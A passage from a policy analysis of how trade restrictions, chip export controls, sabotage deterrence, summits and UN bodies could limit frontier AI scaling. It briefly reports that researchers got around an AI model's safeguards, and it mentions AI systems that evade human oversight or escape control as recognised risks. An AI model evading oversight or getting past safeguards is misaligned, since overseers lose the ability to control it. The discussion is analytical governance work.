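The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned members from trading the chemicals, or products that used them, with countries that had not signed. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank with each new member, until countries had little choice but to join. The protocol also offered rewards, including financial aid for countries that qualified and technical help with the transition, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. An OECD review written when 163 countries had ratified the protocol called the trade restrictions novel. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it.

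Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has used the Montreal Protocol to explain when trade restrictions work. Without the ban on trading CFCs with non-members, factories could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold their CFCs back to members, cancelling part of the reduction. The ban prevented this, but it also hurt the members that imposed it, because they gave up that trade with every country still outside.

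The 30% line above ignores this loss. Suppose members and outsiders stop trading with each other completely. Staying out still costs 10*s*, but joining now costs 3 for restraint plus 10(1 − *s*) for the lost trade with outsiders. A country joins only if

10*s* > 3 + 10(1 − *s*),

which requires members to hold more than 65% of its trade. Below that point the ban drives countries away from the treaty, and above it the ban draws them in. A, with 40% of its trade among the founders, would lose 4 by staying out and 9 by joining.

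The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had an easier task than a coalition on AI would have. CFCs were a small part of any country's trade, so a ban on trading them with countries outside the agreement could not have persuaded a country to join if compliance had been expensive. Companies could make substitutes, however, and the cost of compliance was modest. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that would let a government give up scaling and keep the expected profits and military power. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk by Scher on MIRI's proposal, nevertheless includes the protocol among its precedents.

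### Nordhaus's climate club

A tariff can avoid much of the loss that a ban imposes on members. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that refuse. A small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there. This gives members a selfish reason to enforce the rules. In the paper's model, an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1% and lowers Chinese income by 0.018%.

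He rejected the more common idea of taxing imports according to the emissions from making them, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a tax on traded goods would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. The uniform tariff is deliberately not matched to each product's emissions, since its purpose is to make countries join.

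Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. For each combination, he used a computer to search for a coalition that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving. Without a tariff, no region joined. He also ran simulations that started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with no penalties for outsiders, and the coalition collapsed every time.

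With a tariff, the result depended on the carbon price the club required of its members. At $12.50 and $25 a ton, every region joined when the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. On average, a region joined in 68% of the 40 combinations of carbon price and nonzero tariff. The European Union joined in 83% of them, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%.

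In Nordhaus's worked example for the United States, the carbon price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined the club. Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs and $36.7 billion from charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders. About 70% of the incentive to join therefore depends on his assumption that outsiders do not retaliate.

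The failure at $100 matters most for AI. Restraint costs more as the target rises, but the tariff does the same harm to outsiders. Countries then drop out, and the smaller club has less trade to withhold. A coalition that asked for safety tests and licences would be like Nordhaus's club at $25, while one that asked for a complete halt would be closer to his club at $100. In the example with A, B and C, a government that expected restraint to cost it more than 10 would not join even if it were completely isolated.

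A climate club can also work with a few holdouts. At a carbon price of $50 and a tariff of 6%, two of the 15 regions stay out, and the club still produces gains of $228 billion a year. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, two holdouts might defeat the purpose of an AI coalition. Nordhaus did not model damage with a catastrophic threshold, and he warned that such damage would raise different problems.

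### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Most treaty proposals have the United States and China as founders. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, instead proposes an agreement founded by middle powers, which are countries with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete for the lead in AI.

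The same team's *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explains why such countries might act first. If the best AI also does the best AI research, the leader's advantage keeps growing until the leader can overpower every rival. A middle power can neither win this race nor stop it alone. Its usual option is to ally with a superpower and hope to keep its independence after that superpower wins, which the team calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower keeps control of its AI and chooses to respect its ally.

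A government can accept this argument without thinking that extinction is likely. Even if it expects superintelligence to be perfectly obedient, it still has to ask whom the system would obey. A country that had little chance of winning the race also gives up little by holding back. The premise that the leader's advantage would keep growing is less secure, because it assumes that a rival could not catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods once AI has automated the main steps of research.

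Members of the proposed coalition would place export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree on a list of dangerous kinds of AI research, with a penalty for each. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The sanctions are conditional because a non-member could escape them by joining a system of inspections such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

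All members would impose each penalty together. Outsiders would know in advance what would trigger it, and would have to spread any retaliation over the whole group. Nothing would take effect until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. A small group that was still too weak to hurt a superpower could therefore sign without provoking one.

The population requirement is hard to meet. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than 10% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join them. Even then, 20% of world GDP may be too little. If the coalition also accounted for 20% of an outsider's trade, the outsider in the example would lose 2 from isolation, less than the 3 it would lose from restraint. But trade shares understate the loss when the missing goods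 have no other supplier. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do far more damage to an AI programme than a richer coalition without them.

Conjecture and ControlAI expect the superpowers to join the coalition last. As it grew, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and neither would want to be the one left isolated. The two organisations concede that a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and that economic isolation might then fail to stop it.

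### Certificates and chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less demanding coalition. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose national regulation met an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that contained AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. The standard might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The MIRI draft would ban training above the same 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, whereas this proposal would allow it with a licence.

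Governments already run similar systems in other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of international standards. Ports can refuse or detain ships from countries that neglect shipping rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and his co-authors add that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

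The scheme's most useful idea is to make enforcement the default. Governments often leave it to others to punish a violator. Under this scheme, a country could obtain a certificate only if it had already written the trade restrictions into its own law, so the restrictions would apply unless governments acted together to avoid them. The weakness is that countries could leave in a cascade, just as they could join in one. If a large market left, access to the remaining members would be worth less, and others might follow.

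National regulators would inspect their own companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Small states could ask the organisation to carry out their inspections. But the scheme covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems built under a government's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. This is a serious gap for a limit on scaling, because a government could move its largest training runs into a military programme and keep its certificate.

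MIRI gives a different reason why an agreement could work without every country joining. Its coalition would control chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out. A country without many advanced chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A non-member's existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and members would check that nobody abroad was renting theirs for prohibited work. Members would share their computing clusters for safe uses, and the richer ones would help poorer countries pay for inspections. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly proposes denying high-end hardware to non-signatories and giving members technical support.

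MIRI acknowledges that countries outside the agreement could still hire researchers from member states, host secret projects for members and keep improving algorithms until a smaller cluster was enough. It would therefore apply the research ban to people wherever they went, so a scientist who moved abroad to do prohibited work would risk arrest. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for others to recruit. Its historical examples are less reassuring, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions.

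MIRI also considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and it expects the United States and China to do so early. It explains how a coalition led by both could handle a holdout such as a small state with a few data centres, but not how anyone could make the United States or China join, which the middle-power agreement is meant to do.

### Punishing a country you depend on

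Middle powers buy much of their AI from the United States, and many rely on American military protection. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers, but thinks it would be impossible to persuade countries to adopt their plan. He argues that the plan has no off-ramps and offers large rewards to any member that defects. He also thinks that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and that European governments already have to fear retaliation when they regulate American technology companies.

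In the threshold example, retaliation can keep A from joining. Suppose a superpower accounts for 20% of A's trade and will cut it off if A joins. A then loses 5 by joining instead of 3, and the share that members must hold before A joins rises from 30% to 50%. Members hold 40%, so A stays out. The superpower can also make this threat to one country at a time, starting with the most dependent.

Acting in unison is a weak defence, because the superpower can choose whom to punish. Members could compensate the victim, but they would have to agree on who pays. They could also impose a very heavy penalty on any member that defects. That would hold the coalition together once it existed, but make governments more reluctant to sign.

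The coalition's founders would have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous, because they would be accepting large losses before the coalition had much power. A government that expects a superpower with superintelligence to end its independence has little to gain from a trade deal with that superpower. Later members could join to protect their exports, but the coalition would need persuasion to recruit the first ones.

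Few middle powers seem close to that point. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning national strategies to influence, develop and use the technology in a country's own interests. A government that follows this advice and builds its own AI industry has more to lose from restraint. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might do it anyway if AI made their position desperate enough.

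Another difficulty is that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, as Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. Fully isolating the United States would be the strongest of the listed threats but the least credible, because it would also devastate the countries that imposed it. Refusing to service chipmaking machines would do less damage to everyone, so a superpower would have more reason to believe the threat.

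### Whether trade law would allow it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate against one another's goods. Trager and colleagues think their scheme would still be legal. Governments may restrict trade to protect life and health, provided the restriction is neither arbitrary nor disguised protectionism. The main trade agreement also allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

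A measure that relies on the health exception may have to pass a necessity test, in which judges would consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive one would work. Trager and his co-authors say that controls based on an agreed international standard would probably pass if they were effective against the risks. Chip controls and limits on AI services fit this reasoning well because they apply to the dangerous activity itself. The United States already justifies its rules on selling chips to China on national security grounds.

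A penalty on unrelated goods is harder to defend. Nordhaus expected his uniform tariff to conflict with existing trade law, and thought that fitting it into an obscure exception would damage its legitimacy. He proposed amending the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but warned that any such scheme could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build. The lower steps of the middle-power agreement are therefore easier to defend legally than its embargoes, which would have to rely on the security exception. A country under embargo could claim the same exception to justify retaliating. An amendment could prevent that, but the WTO normally decides by consensus, so the countries the coalition wanted to penalise could block it.

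## The case for withholding chips first and negotiating from a lead

A country that controls the supply of AI chips can withhold them without waiting for a treaty or a coalition. The United States already restricts chip sales to China under its own law. Supporters of this policy want the American government to tighten the restrictions, let its companies develop AI carefully while China is behind, and then use the lead to negotiate an agreement that includes inspections.

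Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents much of this case by comparing two futures. In the better one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a race this close makes everyone less careful, because companies rush out new models and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it leverage.

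Anthropic also wants democracies to lead for political reasons. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and powerful AI could replace those people. Anthropic adds that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold because China cannot yet make enough of its own. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A shortage of chips also slows the search for better algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. This partly answers the objection that algorithmic progress will make chips matter less.

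Withholding chips before negotiating has a better fallback than a treaty. If the talks fail, the United States still has its lead, whereas a treaty that collapses may leave a large stock of chips and a faster race.

### How much time a lead buys

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Whether a lead can provide that time depends on its size and on China's pace.

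Measure the lead in months of progress at the normal pace. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and will let the gap shrink to 6. It works at half the normal pace while China works at the full pace. The gap then closes by half a month every month, so the slowdown can last 24 months. American companies make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, which gives safety researchers 12 extra months. If a shortage of chips holds China to three-quarters of the normal pace, the slowdown can last 48 months and provide 24 extra ones. In general, it can last

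(*L* − *m*) / (*r* − *u*)

months, where *L* is the lead, *m* is the smallest lead the country will accept, *r* is the rival's pace and *u* is its own. If the rival is no faster than the leader, the leader can keep to the slower pace indefinitely. *America First* raises this possibility, asking whether the United States could slow down alone, since it needs China's cooperation only if China could otherwise overtake it.

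A country only 6 months ahead, roughly where MIRI put the United States in 2025, has no lead to spare in this example. A lead of any size gives safety researchers more time only if the leading country slows down. A government that has restricted trade for years to get ahead may not want to give up any of its advantage, and the chip controls do not require it to.

The rival's pace may also depend on the leader's. Anthropic says Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If most of their progress comes from copying, they will slow down when American companies do, but they will also be hard to leave far behind.

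### Amodei's three steps

Chip controls include no commitment to slow down, and Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* adds one. As a first step, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the same kind of continuing access as employees. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

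METR's review of Anthropic is a good argument for this step, because it found an acceleration that public benchmarks had missed. But Chinese officials would have to trust evaluators whom an American company had chosen to admit, so the step is likely to reassure the American public more than Beijing.

The next step is coordination among democracies, whose AI companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve without checks. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

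The third and last step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist that the steps happen in this order, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the third as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The agreement he has in mind would limit the pace of development, and the chip controls would stay in place.

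Anthropic has a commercial interest in this strategy. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his plan. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve its position, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic also asks the government to punish distillation and promote exports of American AI, both of which would help its sales. Anthropic supported chip controls well before Amodei's essay. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told US senators that if they remembered only one point, it should be the one about access to advanced chips.

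Anthropic claims that talks go best from a large lead but gives no historical case in which they did. Its commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for this claim, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### What US law restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It has expanded them unevenly since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip to China, to send one there from a third country, or to transfer one within China. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

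BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 16,000 at 16 bits per operation.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, treated countries differently by tier, and controlled the trained parameters ("weights") of some AI models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

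Meanwhile the US loosened its policy towards China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal commentary website. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits are generous, since they cover the H200, which performs about as many operations as the H100 and has faster memory.

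Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, because the controls covered shipments but not the rental of chips in data centres abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models this way in South-East Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies now needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may have to apply for a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo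 the same way as Chinese companies.

The rule's threshold for a large amount of computing power is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a substantial model, but not a frontier one. It cannot avoid the limit by linking several data centres, because the rule adds their computing power together.

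BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. Chinese chip designers will also find it harder to have their chips made abroad, because factories must presume that an advanced chip is for AI data centres and BIS now accepts fewer ways to show otherwise.

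### The order against two American models

Export controls can reach finished models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported, so American customers lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation and suggests that AI developers consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

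The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement published by the regulatory news service MLex (2026). A senior official also blamed Anthropic's handling of the weakness, saying it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

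Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back gradually and at first restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

The episode shows how quickly a government can act when it has to deal with only one company on its own territory. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training larger ones, so it did not limit scaling. And when BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November, it also removed the export category for model weights. It is now easier for a developer to look up whether a chip needs a licence than to predict whether a model will need one.

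### Denial or conditional pressure?

The present controls would count as conditional sanctions on scaling only if a Chinese company could gain access to chips by training smaller models, passing safety tests or admitting inspectors.

BIS offers no such exchange. Its published conditions for selling the H200 include customer screening by the Chinese buyer and independent tests of the chip in the United States. These conditions cover the chip and who ends up with it, but don't limit what the buyer trains. BIS says the November rule is meant to keep computing power from supporting weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. It promises case-by-case review but names no AI safety practice that would earn a licence.

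| Measure | Who bears the cost | What brings relief | Does relief depend on safer AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling chips to China | Chinese buyers | A licence, for chips up to the H200's class | No |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Chinese companies and the data centres that serve them | A licence after case-by-case review | Not under any stated condition |
| Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion | Countries through which chips reach China | Stopping the evasion | No |
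| The June order | Anthropic and its customers | A review of the security concerns | Partly, though no standard was public |

The penalties for tolerating evasion come closest to a conditional sanction on other governments. BIS says it may restrict a country's exports to the United States or make it harder for that country to buy chips. A government can avoid these penalties by policing its data centres, which would help deny chips to China but would not oblige the government to limit AI development itself.

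The chip export controls give China no comparable choice. If its government stopped every large training run and invited inspectors in, Chinese companies would face the same licence rules as if it had doubled its AI budget. The controls can still delay China, which may be worthwhile. But they don't reward restraint, and they give Beijing some reason to spend more on making its own chips.

Amodei's third step has the same problem. If the United States means to keep its export controls whatever China agrees to, it cannot offer to relax them in return for limits on training. It would have to bargain with something else, such as a slowdown of its own. China might value that highly if it was far behind, but it would also be wary of an agreement that kept it in second place.

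*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, proposes a form of conditional access. Democracies would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit less friendly countries that met their standards. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. But the standards would include giving up AI-powered repression as well as managing AI's risks. Giving up that repression would require the Chinese Communist Party to change how it governs, a much larger concession than accepting a cap on training.

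There is a good argument for refusing to trade chips for promises, because a government can drop its promise at any time and the seller cannot take back chips it has delivered. Renting out chips avoids this problem, because the owner can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. BIS could license Chinese companies to rent more computing power in data centres outside China if they kept their training runs below a fixed size and let inspectors verify this. It already distinguishes between uses of the same chips, since the November rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites.

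The value of such an offer is uncertain. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese companies may want the chips more than their government does. If so, the offer would put the most pressure on the companies, which cannot sign an international agreement.

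### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a threat that does depend on a rival's conduct. It combines chip controls with what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly interfering with training, then attack the data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. The chip controls are meant mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

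Unlike withholding chips, the threat of sabotage gives each great power a reason for restraint, because a state that abandons its bid for dominance is no longer a target. The threat also needs no treaty. The three authors think such sabotage is already possible because large data centres are vulnerable.

The main objection is that threatening sabotage invites escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of how close the rival is. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance, and expects to lose 20 from retaliation if it sabotages the rival. If sabotage is sure to work, the state gains by attacking once it puts the rival's chance of success above 20%. If the rival puts its own chance at 10% while the state puts it at 30%, the rival expects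 no attack even though the state has reason to attack. Such misjudgements are likely when outsiders can miss even a doubling of one company's pace.

The danger of an attack grows with the lead that Anthropic wants. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. On the logic of sabotage, China would have most reason to attack just before that happened, even if American companies planned to use their lead for safety research. Hendrycks et al. would reduce the risk by having states make their steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. These measures might save lives in an attack, but rivals would still have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

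## The case for diplomacy and national self-regulation

Governments sometimes give up dangerous weapons before any treaty obliges them to. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty that bans them opened for signature. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. By contrast, their governments had taken nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed that July.

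Supporters of diplomacy hope that limits on AI can spread before countries agree on inspections and penalties. A government might restrain its own companies to avoid damage at home from an AI system that escapes control, to gain a reputation for responsibility, or to win the goodwill of a partner that cares about the issue. China's first binding rules on chatbots took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even rivals can settle a narrow point quickly. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, recalls that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

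A government can also drop such limits quickly. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order requiring reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union has delayed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Because self-regulation lasts only while a government wants it, diplomats have to change what governments want.

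### What soft power can and cannot do

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, coined the term "soft power" in 1990 for influence through attraction and persuasion rather than coercion or payment. In his essay collection *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (2023), he traces it to culture, ideology and international institutions. Institutions matter most for limiting AI, because a country may not have to coerce others if it supports institutions through which they choose to limit themselves.

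Nye's account of when soft power works is discouraging for anyone who wants to use it to influence Beijing. Soft power matters more where many people share political power, because politicians must consider what voters and legislators think of the country seeking influence. In 2003 the Turkish government could not let American troops cross its territory because American policies had become so unpopular with the public and in parliament. Authoritarian Uzbekistan was much more willing to provide bases. Nye writes that a dictator can often ignore another country's popularity when deciding whether helping it serves his interests.

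American popularity would therefore influence South Korea or Brazil more than China. But persuasion doesn't always depend on popularity. A Chinese leader who dislikes the United States can still believe a Chinese scientist who warns him that AI agents may escape control.

Nye also thinks soft power is better at shaping the general environment than at winning specific concessions. It is therefore better suited to building a widespread expectation that companies will test their models before release than to persuading another government to accept a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with foreign inspectors on site.

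Attraction can also take a long time to build. In *Soft Power and American Foreign Policy*, Nye (2004) writes that the Japanese public came to like Japan's security treaty with the United States only over decades, and that Japanese politicians then began to build it into their foreign policy. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of agents could be 6 to 12 months away, diplomats will have to rely on relationships and institutions that already exist.

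### How foreign opinion could become domestic law

Foreign opinion limits a company only after several groups have acted. Scientists from different countries first have to agree on what the risk is. Governments then publish a standard, such as a list of tests that a developer must run before training a larger model, and someone checks whether countries meet it. A country that does not meet it loses some of its partners' goodwill. Finally, that country's own regulator has to adopt the standard, because foreign diplomats cannot fine its companies or refuse them a licence.

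The two-country example shows how these steps work together. Let *x* be what a country gets by racing while the other restrains itself, and let *g* be the goodwill it loses whenever it races. If it puts the chance of the other's restraint at *q*, restraint is worth 1 + 2*q* and racing is worth 2 + (*x* − 2)*q* − *g*. Restraint is better when

*q*(4 − *x*) > 1 − *g*.

If *x* is 2.5 and no goodwill is lost, *q* has to be above two-thirds, as before. If scientists convince the government that racing alone is more dangerous than it thought, so that *x* falls to 2, *q* only has to be above one-half. If there is also a loss of goodwill worth 0.25, *q* only has to be above three-eighths.

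If *x* is 4, as in the original prisoner's dilemma, the country gains 1 by racing, so it restrains itself only if racing would lose it more than 1 in goodwill. Few governments value their reputation that highly when military power is at stake, so diplomats probably have to convince them of the danger first.

### What the summits promised

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. The table covers the main statement from each, none of them binding.

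| Summit | What signatories promised | Who signed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To cooperate on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work on shared thresholds for severe risks and guidelines for testing | 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU | China, which attended the ministers' meeting |
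| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To promote secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary projects | 86 countries and two international organisations at publication, including the United States and China | No major AI power |

The UK government (2023) described the Bletchley text as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The Seoul ministers discussed where the limits should be. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes that their examples of severe risk included models that develop ways to evade human oversight. Of the four statements, the Seoul ministers' statement came closest to setting a limit on AI, but China did not join it.

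Sixteen companies separately pledged at Seoul to publish the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, China's Zhipu AI and the Emirati company G42. In principle this was a promise to stop scaling under stated conditions, but each company would set the conditions itself.

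The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text said too little about national security. Neither government was resisting a strict limit, since the statement contained no thresholds.

The New Delhi declaration attracted more countries by requiring less of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 endorsements. China signed even though it was "all but absent" from the summit, which TIME described as partly a trade fair. Because signing required so little, a country's signature gives other governments almost no indication of how it will behave.

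The summits have had more influence through a scientific report than through their declarations. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review by experts from many countries. According to Tanner and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, draws partly on that review and requires incident reports in four risk categories. They also summarise a meeting where participants noted that international safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, scientists have helped to shape law in both countries without threatening or paying anyone. But their influence has been on how dangers are classified and reported, and SB 53 sets no limit on the size of a model.

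### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations recorded 117 votes for appointing the panel's 40 members and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach".

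Being outvoted by 115 doesn't seem to have hurt the United States much, perhaps because the majority still wants to buy what it sells. In June 2026 Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union all joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. According to participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, many members wanted reassurance from Washington because they were worried about keeping access to American models after the order against Fable 5, rather than about American safety rules.

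The UN's AI panel reports every year, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years to complete an assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, explains that the IPCC is slower because governments help choose its questions and approve its summaries. The AI panel works independently of governments and publishes shorter briefs between its annual reports, which receive less scientific scrutiny. But governments will find its findings easier to dismiss than a summary they have approved line by line. Four of the panel's members also work mainly for large American technology companies.

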